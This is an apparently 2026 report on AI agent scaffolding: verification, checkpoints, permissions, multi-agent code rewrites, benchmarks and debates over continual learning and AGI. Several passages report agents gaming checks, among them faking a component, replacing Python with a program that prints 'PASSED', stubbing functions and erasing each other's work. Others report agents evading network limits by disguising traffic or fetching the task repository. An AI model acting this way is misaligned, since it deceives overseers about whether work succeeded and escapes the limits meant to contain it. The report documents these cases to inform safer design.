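A check also has to run somewhere the agent can't alter it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which presents a corrected set of 642 programming tasks, found that some agents made a fake version of a software component they could not download. Their solutions passed the tests in the agents' workspace but failed the same tests in a clean copy. The paper also showed that a scripted agent could get full marks under the old procedure by replacing the Python program with one that always printed "PASSED".

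Agents that ran tests after their last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task as agents that didn't, with the scaffold, programming language and length of the run held constant.

### Retries and saved checkpoints

If a request fails because of a problem that may go away on its own, such as a dropped connection, the scaffold waits and retries it. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the job's state that lets the agent resume from that point after a crash instead of starting again.

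Suppose each step has a 1% chance of a crash that wipes out all unsaved work. An agent would need an average of about 173 steps to finish a 100-step job without checkpoints, but about 101 with a checkpoint after every step. A 500-step job would take about 15,000 steps without checkpoints and 505 with them, which makes checkpoints a practical necessity for most long jobs.

Repeating a step is dangerous when the first attempt has already taken effect. Suppose an agent asks a bank to pay a supplier $5,000. The payment goes through, but the connection drops before the bank's confirmation arrives. If the scaffold treats the missing confirmation as a failure and sends the request again, the supplier gets $10,000. Restoring a checkpoint from just before the payment would also lead the agent to pay twice.

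Engineers usually prevent this with an idempotency key, a unique code sent with each request. The scaffold saves the code before it sends the payment and uses the same one for every retry. A bank that has already received the code returns the original result instead of paying again. Ordinary software should store and resend the request, because a model asked to write it again might change the amount or create a new code.

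If the outside service doesn't support such codes, the safeguard fails, and the scaffold has to check whether the action took effect or ask a person. A checkpoint can also preserve an earlier mistake. If the agent misread the invoice before the checkpoint, resuming the job brings back the wrong amount.

### Permissions and human approval

Permissions limit the damage from mistakes that get past the checks. Before carrying out a tool call, the scaffold compares it with a set of rules and allows it, refuses it or holds it for a person's approval. The rules might let an agent read any customer's booking, require approval for refunds above $100 and forbid it to delete accounts.

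These limits work best when software enforces them, because a written instruction relies on the model to obey it. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, with the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting websites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own repository in 25 of those 32. The researchers then blocked every connection except the one to the model. In one run, a Gemini model disguised a request for a software component as traffic to the permitted address, and the block stopped that too.

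Human approval is slower, and it works only if the person understands what they are approving. Someone who sees "update customer records" can't tell whether the agent is about to correct one address or overwrite 10,000. Constant requests can also make people careless. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a busy person may approve the harmful one without reading it. A scaffold can reduce both problems by asking only about actions that are expensive or hard to reverse and by showing exactly what will change.

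### Dividing work among agents

In a scaffold with several agents, a lead agent gives part of the job to a subagent, which usually starts with an empty context, works with a limited set of tools and returns a report. Separate contexts keep the details of one part from crowding out those of another. One agent can also review another's work without seeing the reasoning that led to it, which may make the reviewer less likely to accept a mistake in the work.

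Dividing work among agents costs money, and information can get lost when one agent hands work to another. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes a comparison in which a model received the same request for a game in two setups. Working alone, it produced a broken game in 20 minutes for $9. In a scaffold with several agents, it produced a working game in six hours for $200. Because the scaffolded attempt cost 22 times as much, the better result may have come from dividing the work, from doing more of it, or from both.

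At Salesforce, dividing the work did not make the results consistent. Sharma and Hegde's team wanted an agent to reduce wasted computing capacity across thousands of services. In 86% of containers, the packages in which the services run, programs used less than 20% of the processor capacity reserved for them. The team could not simply lower the reservations, because a service might have conflicting settings in different files, and even experienced engineers often had to investigate which one took effect.

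The team started with one agent and added each exception it discovered to the prompt, but the agent still struggled with unfamiliar services. The team then assigned discovery, planning, changes and verification to separate agents, but the same input could still produce different plans on different runs. Newer models, better prompts and reviewer agents did not solve the problem.

Reliability improved when the team stopped using the model for optimization. In the final system, one agent works out which settings control a service and produces a structured description. Conventional software then calculates the best settings by integer linear programming, a method for choosing the best combination of whole numbers under constraints. Another agent makes the changes, and compilers, automatic tests and other programs check them.

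Sharma and Hegde write that reliability "improved dramatically", but they give no success rates from before or after. The calculation always produces the same answer from the same description, but the first agent can still get the description wrong. Their account supports the limited but useful conclusion that a job with an exact method of solution should go to software that uses that method. It also shows that upgrading the model did not fix a poor design, though they do not name the models.

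### Two large rewrites

Bun and GitHub's Copilot show how much an agent can do with a good scaffold when reliable checks already exist. Bun is a program for running JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and small memory mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes, but Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would need a year to translate Bun into Rust.

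*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used an early version of Claude Fable 5. The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate the program into Rust, and Claude recorded the rules in a guide. Other agents worked out when the program could safely release each piece of memory. Sumner tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong.

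About two minutes into the full run, agents began using commands that hid or erased one another's unfinished work. Sumner had Claude change the workflow to forbid those commands. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, some agents replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Written instructions could not protect the machine from some of Bun's tests, which used too much memory and disk space, so he had the operating system limit memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

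The agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and nearly a thousand failing test files. Bun's test suite is written in TypeScript, so the same tests, which make more than a million comparisons, could check both versions. Willison (2026) called the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

By July, Sumner's team had found and fixed 19 regressions, features that the rewrite had broken. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, Zig always ran a command inside an error check, while Rust removed the whole check, including the command, from the version that users get. The reviewers missed the mistake, as the writer had, because the new code resembled the old code, and the tests passed because it worked in the version for developers.

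GitHub used agents to rewrite a scaffold, the Copilot runtime, which manages sessions, tools and model calls for its coding agents. In about 14.5 weeks, the agents translated it from TypeScript into more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who led the work, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. According to Toub's figures, as reported in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), the models cost $120,000 and the project took roughly three weeks of his own time, compared with an estimated year or two for a whole team.

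GitHub promoted the migration of its Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers this true only in a narrow sense, because teammates built the connections to other software and reviewed the work. No one read all of the Rust code. Unlike Sumner, who replaced everything at once, the team moved one component at a time. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 sets of changes, with automatic tests and human review. The team kept releasing new versions throughout.

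Both projects had an unusual advantage. As Engineer's Codex points out, the old program serves as a specification for the new one, so agents can compare the two. The main danger is that the old program behaves in ways nobody has documented or tested. A team designing a new product has no old program to compare it with, and may not yet know how the product should behave.

### Simple and elaborate scaffolds on the same model

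Changing the scaffold can greatly change a model's score, especially for older models. GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Lite with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one, according to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of another set of tasks with a scaffold designed for programming but 34% with a general one. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study by Starace in which changing the scaffold moved the same model's score by up to 28 percentage points on GAIA, the question-answering benchmark that the Princeton team used.

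The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) found that a scaffold's complexity did not predict success, so the gaps above do not show that more elaborate scaffolds are better. GPT-4o solved 23.2% of tasks in SWE-agent, which lets the model choose its own actions, but 38.8% in Agentless, which leads it through a narrow fixed procedure. The survey also reports that a better model scored much higher with the same simple scaffold. In mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines long, replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.5 raised the score from 52.8% to 76.8%.

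*SWE-Bench Pro V2* compared three recent models, each in the scaffolds mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode. In mini-SWE-agent, a model can only type commands into a terminal, and the scaffold stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
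| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, differences between models 2.7% and differences between scaffolds 0.3%. The scaffold had a larger effect on cost, and Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent as in Pi. These results favor the view that strong models need little help, although the models' success rates were already close to 100%, so scaffolds had little room to raise them.

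A scaffold that hardly changes a strong model's score can still prevent a large share of its remaining failures, which matters to users who need very high reliability. Moving Inkling from the Pi scaffold to OpenCode raised its score by 7.5 percentage points and cut its failures by 47%. The same change raised Kimi K3's score by only 1.7 points but cut its failures by about 43%. The Kimi K3 result is imprecise because it depends on about 11 tasks.

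In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also tested harder and more open-ended work, running ten models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. OpenCode, the more elaborate scaffold, helped weaker models more than stronger ones in repairing existing programs. But when agents had to write a whole program or complete a broader task, only the more capable models could make good use of its extra features.

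The team then added features to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and tested them on writing whole programs. Structured tools and subagents designed for the task gave the most consistent gains. Compressing the context and adding general-purpose subagents sometimes made results worse. A combination of features raised the scores of the two models tested by 7.4 and 6.2 percentage points. All the models ran without extended reasoning, so the gains might differ for models that reason before acting.

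Further refinement may matter less once a scaffold is well designed. GitHub compared its Copilot scaffold with Claude Code and Codex on five benchmarks, with the same models in each scaffold. The differences in success were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. GitHub was evaluating its own product, but its finding of no clear advantage in success is more credible than a claim of superiority would be.

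### Whether better models will absorb the scaffold

Brockman's comparison of scaffolding to training wheels fits some of this evidence. To-do lists, reminders and detailed instructions mostly make up for a model's weaknesses, so they become less useful as the model improves. Models can also build some tools for themselves. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, Astra wrote a program to solve a maze game, extended it to handle moving guards and wrote another to check its predictions against the game.

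Other parts of the software do jobs that a model can't do by being more intelligent. A model whose weights stay fixed can't remember yesterday's work unless something stores it. If a bank's confirmation never arrived, reasoning can't establish whether the bank made the payment, so somebody has to look it up. An agent's permissions have to be controlled from outside it, because an agent that controlled its own would have no real limits.

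People need similar support. Companies keep records, number their invoices and require a second signature on large payments, however capable their employees are. General AI may therefore always be a system of models and other software, but building it need not take decades, because much of the software already exists and agents can help to connect it.

Work that the model seems to have absorbed has sometimes moved from customers to AI companies instead. Any OpenAI customer can now turn on preserved reasoning and compaction, but OpenAI had to build the software behind them. Sumner likewise says he would have had to write his own scaffold if Claude Code had not been able to coordinate so many agents. This shortens the route for all the product's users, because one company does the engineering once.

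Establishing what counts as a correct result in a particular organization is the hardest work to share. Salesforce's engineers had to find out which of several conflicting settings controlled each service. A better model might discover this faster, but no general-purpose model or scaffold has the answer built in. Bun and GitHub already had working programs and extensive tests to compare against, and they finished in days and months, respectively. The case for a long engineering effort is strongest for jobs where nobody has yet written down how to recognize a correct result.

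## Abilities that may need new research

A better scaffold gets more out of a model, but it cannot supply an ability that nobody knows how to build. The possible examples raised most often in this dispute are learning on the job, coping with unfamiliar settings and operating ordinary computer programs. Past progress gives some idea of how long these abilities will take if they need only engineering, but very little if they need a new idea.

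### Steady work and missing ideas

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, sort advances in AI into three sizes. "Business-as-usual" work applies known methods. A standard breakthrough is an idea on the scale of OpenAI's o1, which introduced reasoning models. A paradigm shift is a change that reshapes the field, such as the introduction of pretrained transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models.

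When known methods improve an ability, forecasters can extrapolate from the trend. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o (May 2024) scored 43.8% and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 70.8%, while people average 88.9%. The models' scores rose by 1.8 points a month, so at the same pace a model would match the human average about ten months after GPT-5, though the pace may change.

An ability stuck at zero has no trend to extrapolate. If researchers have a 10% chance each year of finding the missing idea, the median wait is between six and seven years, but there is a 10% chance they find it in the first year and a 10% chance they are still looking after 22. The median wait roughly doubles if the annual chance is 5%, but nobody can measure the annual chance. Patel told Karpathy in their October 2025 interview that he had no idea whether continual learning would take five, ten or 50 years.

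*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a forum post, lists six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. It claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. This is an overstatement, since newer agents break fewer rules and judge their own success better than older ones did. The post's claim that progress in basic science is hard to predict is more defensible.

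Researchers often can't tell beforehand whether a missing ability needs new research or more engineering. Training a model on problems with checkable answers looks simple in hindsight, yet o1, which was trained this way, came out a year and a half after GPT-4.

### Why agents do not learn on the job

Developers have several reasons to keep a model's weights fixed while it is in use. All customers normally share the same weights, so a correction from one company would affect all the others and might reveal private information. The weights also store everything the model knows in one overlapping set of numbers, so adjusting them to fit new examples can damage older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Finally, developers test a specific set of weights before release, and if those weights kept changing, the tests would gradually stop applying to the model in use.

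*A Definition of AGI* suggests getting around some of these problems by adding a small set of weights, such as a LoRA adapter, that changes continually while the main model stays fixed. Each customer could have a separate adapter. But the adapter would still need some signal of what to learn, and most jobs don't produce a score that could serve as one.

Agents therefore rely on their context. Patel compared how much information a model stores per token in its weights and in its context, using a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. The model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 0.07 bits of storage in the weights for each token. In use, it sets aside about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the context to working memory. But the context can't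 simply keep growing, because ten million tokens of accumulated experience would take up 3.2 terabytes in that model.

Notes and retrieval can get around this limit by replacing learning wherever somebody can state the lesson, as with a customer's address or a rule for counting booking days. They help less with skills that are hard to put into words. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, imagines teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving written instructions to the next, who has never played. No student learns to play this way, however good the instructions become.

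Patel also found that Claude Code would undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the session summary left out the reason for it. *A Definition of AGI* calls using long contexts in place of memory a "capability contortion". It argues that this is inefficient, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that build up context over days or weeks.

### Whether agents can replace workers without it

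Patel considers the lack of continual learning the main obstacle to replacing office workers. By June 2025 he had spent more than 100 hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, pick clips for social media and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these short, self-contained language tasks, and still paid a person to do the work. The models could improve within a session, making good suggestions after he rewrote a bad paragraph and told them it was bad, but they kept none of that improvement in the next session.

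He concluded from this that people are useful at work less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements. He thought that if AI progress stopped that month, less than 25% of white-collar jobs would disappear. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, had told him that companies could automate such jobs within five years even if progress stalled, because data on each task is easy to collect.

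Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that models stuck at their current level would still transform the economy. He argued that people would reorganize work around what the models could do rather than give up when a model didn't fit a job designed for a person. This answers Patel's claim about economic impact better than his claim about employees, because a company can redesign its work around a model's weaknesses without the model being able to replace an employee.

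Another reply is that learning in context and frequent retraining will be enough. Khoja and Hiscott quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that models already learn in context, and that developers might train them to specialize in it or even update their weights as they go. Developers can also teach common skills in advance. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that now build environments where models practice using a web browser or creating financial models in Excel.

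Patel takes this practice as evidence for his side. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job, training them in specific skills beforehand is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent. But a company that expects models to learn on the job soon might still teach one Excel to earn money from it next year. Retraining works best, though, for what millions of workers have in common. A developer may never learn the preferences of one employer's customers, and if it does, it can only include them in the next model. Retraining can cover an accountant's general skills much more easily than what the video editor in Patel's example has learned about his audience after six months.

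Patel expects continual learning to be solved gradually. He wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site in December 2025 that it would probably progress much as in-context learning has, with early versions in 2026 and human-level learning after another five to ten years. In-context learning became prominent with GPT-3 in 2020 and is still improving. Patel also expects continual learning to bring enormous benefits, because copies of one model could pool what each had learned in a different job.

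The 2026 evidence on memory is mixed. Codex can now carry notes from one context window to the next, but Forrester observed in September that current models don't adapt to a user's preferences over months or build shared context as a colleague does. Researchers are also studying learning after training outside language models. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a system for robots that predicts the effects of actions and corrects itself while planning, for instance when an object weighs less than expected. It shows that learning in use is possible in a narrow setting, but learning a profession would require much more.

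### Learning in unfamiliar settings

ARC Prize set a human baseline for ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games by first giving them to about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. Counting actions matters because an agent that wins by trying everything hasn't learned the way a person does.

Until recently, models did very poorly at these games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models of spring 2026. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports later scores of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold. A forecast that extended the spring trend would have been far too low. An ability can seem for years to require a new idea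 and then turn out to be achievable with methods developers already had.

Astra also learned efficiently. With the scaffold that preserves its reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could solve the games. In its notes, Astra used its own shorthand for positions, controls and planned moves to predict what would happen next.

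How much this proves depends on what Astra was trained on. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, told Fast Company that AI companies had raised their scores on an earlier version by "preemptive brute forcing", meaning that they tried to guess every possible task in advance and train on it. In remarks reposted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, he predicted that they would do the same with ARC-AGI-3, at greater expense. The official test's games are unpublished, so Astra could not have memorized their solutions, but it may have trained on many games of the same kind. The human baseline has a similar weakness, since most adults have played games before.

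Astra's learning also ended with each game. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) points out that the model discards the notation it invents and can't build on it in later tasks. A person who had played 20 of the games would probably start the next with better habits. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures how well an agent learns within one task, but learning on the job also requires using what was learned in later tasks.

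### Operating ordinary computer programs

Most office software is designed for a person with a screen, a keyboard and a mouse. An agent that operates it has to interpret an image, choose where to click, and notice when a window or an error message has interrupted the job. Patel gave three reasons in June 2025 to expect slow progress. First, developers may have to let an agent work for two hours before they can tell whether it succeeded, and processing images adds to the compute each attempt needs. Second, no collection of recorded computer use is comparable to the text on the internet. Third, even simple-looking ideas in AI take a long time to get working.

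Scores have risen anyway. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of tasks on a simulated computer, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Time per task fell by nearly half, while failures fell by a fifth, from 34.3% to 27.4%. On a log scale, that is about a tenth of a "nine" of reliability, where each nine is a tenfold cut in failures. OpenAI also published a score of 41.4% for Astra on AutomationBench, which AGI Society lists too.

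Patel's own test is whether an agent can do a small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week. The agent would have to find receipts on various websites, email people for missing invoices, and fill in and submit the form. He gave even odds of this by 2028. If the job consisted of five independent tasks as hard as those in OSWorld 2.0, and any failure ruined the result, Astra would complete it about 20% of the time (0.726⁵ ≈ 0.20). Checks and retries would raise that figure, though the harder steps of a real tax return would lower it.

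Of the three abilities, computer use looks most like an engineering problem. Known training methods keep improving it, developers can build more practice environments, and an agent can sometimes avoid the screen by writing code that controls the program directly. The remaining work is the slow improvement in reliability that Karpathy described. Unusual in-house software is the exception, because an agent can't practice on it in advance and has to learn it while using it.

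### Scoring general intelligence by ability

*A Definition of AGI* scores AI systems separately on ten abilities, each worth ten points, which helps to locate gaps in what they can do. Hendrycks and colleagues took the abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from more than a century of ability tests.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
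|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The score of zero for memory storage covers tasks such as recalling yesterday's conversation or formatting a balance sheet to a standard that colleagues discussed earlier in the week. A scaffold that keeps good notes could do some of these tasks, so the score depends on whether one tests the model alone or the whole system.

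The total can hide a serious weakness. As the framework's developers say themselves, a system could score 90 with no long-term memory and still have a kind of amnesia. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to equal weights for this reason, and doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions deserves to be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a score that punishes weak abilities. It replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages,

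score = (average of *x*ᵖ)^(1/*p*)

where *x* is the mark for each ability as a share of its maximum, and a lower *p* gives more weight to the worst marks. At *p* = 1, GPT-5 scores 57%. At *p* = 0.5 it scores 49%. As *p* approaches zero, the formula becomes the geometric mean, and a single zero brings the whole score to zero.

At that extreme, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, although GPT-5 was plainly better, and a single point for memory would raise GPT-5 to 49%. No formula can determine how much a missing ability matters for a particular job, so the ten separate scores are more informative than any total.

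In October 2025, Khoja, who helped develop the framework, and Hiscott thought that steady work could close every gap except memory storage, which needed a breakthrough but probably not a paradigm shift. Their confidence is better supported for some abilities than for others. Models did much better on a visual IQ test when they got the puzzles as text, which suggests they could reason about the puzzles but had trouble seeing them. On IntPhys 2, which asks whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. There was also no trend to extrapolate, though Khoja and Hiscott still expected ordinary engineering to help.

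Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model with full marks in every other area would still need more than half the points for memory storage, so these estimates assume that somebody makes the breakthrough in time.

The framework's website lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the framework's grounding in human testing but notes that it does not specify whether a system may rely on a person's prompts. This omission is significant for agents, which are supposed to work without such prompts.

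### The case that language models are the wrong route

Chollet, Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think these abilities are missing for the same reason. They give different arguments, which are stronger when taken together.

Under Chollet's definition, having many skills is not evidence of intelligence, because a developer can add skills by using more data and computing power. According to The Decoder, he argues that the success of ever larger models blurred the distinction between skill and intelligence. His evidence was that scores on the original ARC puzzles barely improved as models grew enormously, up to GPT-4.5. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a related complaint on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

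Sutton argues that buying skills can never be enough because the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, a view he and Khurram Javed defend as the "big world hypothesis" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. On this view, whatever an agent knows is an approximation that will be wrong somewhere, so it has to keep correcting itself from its own experience. A model with fixed weights cannot do this, however large it is. Sutton estimates that language models account for about a quarter of intelligence. According to Khoja and Hiscott, LeCun has argued that an intuitive grasp of how physical things behave may require more fundamental advances. Results on the IntPhys 2 benchmark fit that view.

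If all this is right, further spending on language models will help them cover more known tasks without making them better learners, and agents will keep failing when a job differs from what developers anticipated. The spending also diverts money and talent. Chollet said in 2024 that OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years, and Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeated the remark in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*.

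Many researchers shared at least part of this doubt. In a March 2025 survey by the AAAI, a scientific society for AI, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). Their answers reflect the state of AI at the time, when reasoning models were six months old and the best agents had a 50% time horizon of about an hour. Because the question was about scaling, someone who expected one more idea as important as o1 could have given the same answer as someone who rejected language models entirely.

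Karpathy disputes the comparison with animals behind Sutton's view. He argues that evolution must have built in much of what animals seem to learn from scratch, since a zebra can run within minutes of birth. He considers pretraining a crude but practical substitute for evolution. Patel answered that evolution supplies a way of learning, whereas pretraining supplies knowledge. Karpathy thinks pretraining supplies both, because predicting text also teaches a model to learn from its context. He would like to remove some of the knowledge because models rely on it too much. Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas goes further and calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains an open-ended range of other abilities.

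Sutton's own research complicates the view that language models are the wrong route. He says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a training method that repeatedly resets a few little-used parts of a network so that it can keep learning. He has founded a company to build agents that learn this way, so he has an interest in the claim. But if he is right, developers might be able to use these ideas in language models, which would make them an incomplete route rather than a wrong one.

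### What the results of 2026 change

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are the hardest for the critics to explain, because Chollet designed the test to expose the weakness he saw in language models. According to Pixel Magazine, he responded that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and he moved his forecast for AGI earlier. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive and claimed some vindication, since he had argued for years that AI needed explicit symbolic models of the world and Astra had written such models in its notes. His main question was how robust the ability is. Some of the dispute is therefore about what to call these systems. A system that reasons at length, writes symbolic notes and builds its own tools is still a language model running in a loop, but it is not the kind of system critics had in mind in 2020.

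Mathematical work from 2026 counts against another claim, that language models can only rearrange what people have already written. An internal OpenAI model produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, and OpenAI then used Astra to put the proof into a form a computer could check. AGI Society notes that the result can't be credited to Astra alone, because two systems were involved. That matters for whether Astra is AGI, but much less for whether this route to AGI is wrong, since both systems came from the same line of research.

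Neither result tests Sutton's argument, because the big world hypothesis is about settings where knowledge goes out of date. The rules of mathematics and of ARC Prize's games don't change, so a model with fixed weights stays current, and a program can check its answers. Huxiu mentions a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran on its own. It fell behind on the rent, approved leave requests indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in its first four months. Plenty of new shops lose money, and one case can't show that the agent failed because it lacked continual learning. A better test would compare the agent's decisions in its sixth month with those in its first, with the same weights and nobody correcting its notes.

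## From an agent's output to finished work

An agent can write correct code in minutes, but the company's product may not improve that week. Someone still has to review the code, combine it with the rest of the program and release it, and people do much of that work at the same pace as before. Researchers have begun to measure how much of agents' extra output becomes finished work. The results help explain why agents can improve quickly while the companies that use them change slowly.

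### From a code change to a release

Suppose an agent corrects a function that left out the last day of a booking, and the automated tests pass. It submits the correction as a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it enters the main program. The reviewer still has to know whether the billing program, which uses the same function, has been adding the missing day itself. If it has, customers will be charged for one day too many after the correction.

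After the reviewer approves the change, the team integrates it, which means merging it with changes colleagues made in the meantime and testing the combination. The company then releases the new version, perhaps to a few customers first.

If writing takes a share *w* of the total time and agents make it *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *w* + *w*/*s*)

The table shows the result when writing takes 30% of the time.

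| Speed of writing | Speed of the whole process |
|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 1.18 times faster |
| 5 times faster | 1.32 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 1.37 times faster |
| Instant | 1.43 times faster |

If writing code takes 30% of development time, making it instant still leaves the other 70%, so the whole process can be at most 1.43 times faster (1/0.7). The 30% is realistic. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* reports an estimate by the consultancy Bain that writing and testing code takes 25% to 35% of the development lifecycle, which would put the limit between 1.33 and 1.54. This limit no longer applies if agents speed up the other stages too. If writing were instant and everything else took half as long, the whole process would be 2.9 times faster.

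The formula describes how long one change takes. For a steady flow of changes, the slowest stage limits how many the team finishes. Suppose a team can write 20 changes a week, review 25 and integrate 30, so it finishes 20. If agents triple the writing to 60, the team finishes 25 and the review queue grows by 35 a week. If the agents' changes also take 25% longer to review, the team can review only 20 a week, so it finishes no more than it did before.

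O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* quotes a June 2026 talk by Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic. Fung said that writing code and tests rarely slows the team down anymore, but verification, code review and security now do.

### How much faster developers work

METR ran the best-known trial of whether AI speeds up the writing stage. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects between February and June 2025, and METR randomly selected the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed it had made them faster. The trial is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the coding agents that Karpathy said began to work in December 2025.

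METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Leaving out such a task excludes a tenfold speed-up from the data, so the true effect was probably larger than METR's estimate. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. In addition, developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

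Asking people directly avoids these problems but introduces others. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how far the developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed.

METR has since tried a design in which everyone uses AI. In its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The gain is large for one change of model, but it comes from a single task with an easily measured result, and nobody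 had to review or release the work.

### What hundreds of firms finished

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which Ars Technica covered in October 2026, examines what happens after code is written. It uses records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The August version covers about 300 million events, such as code changes, completed tasks and meetings, from 700,000 workers at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

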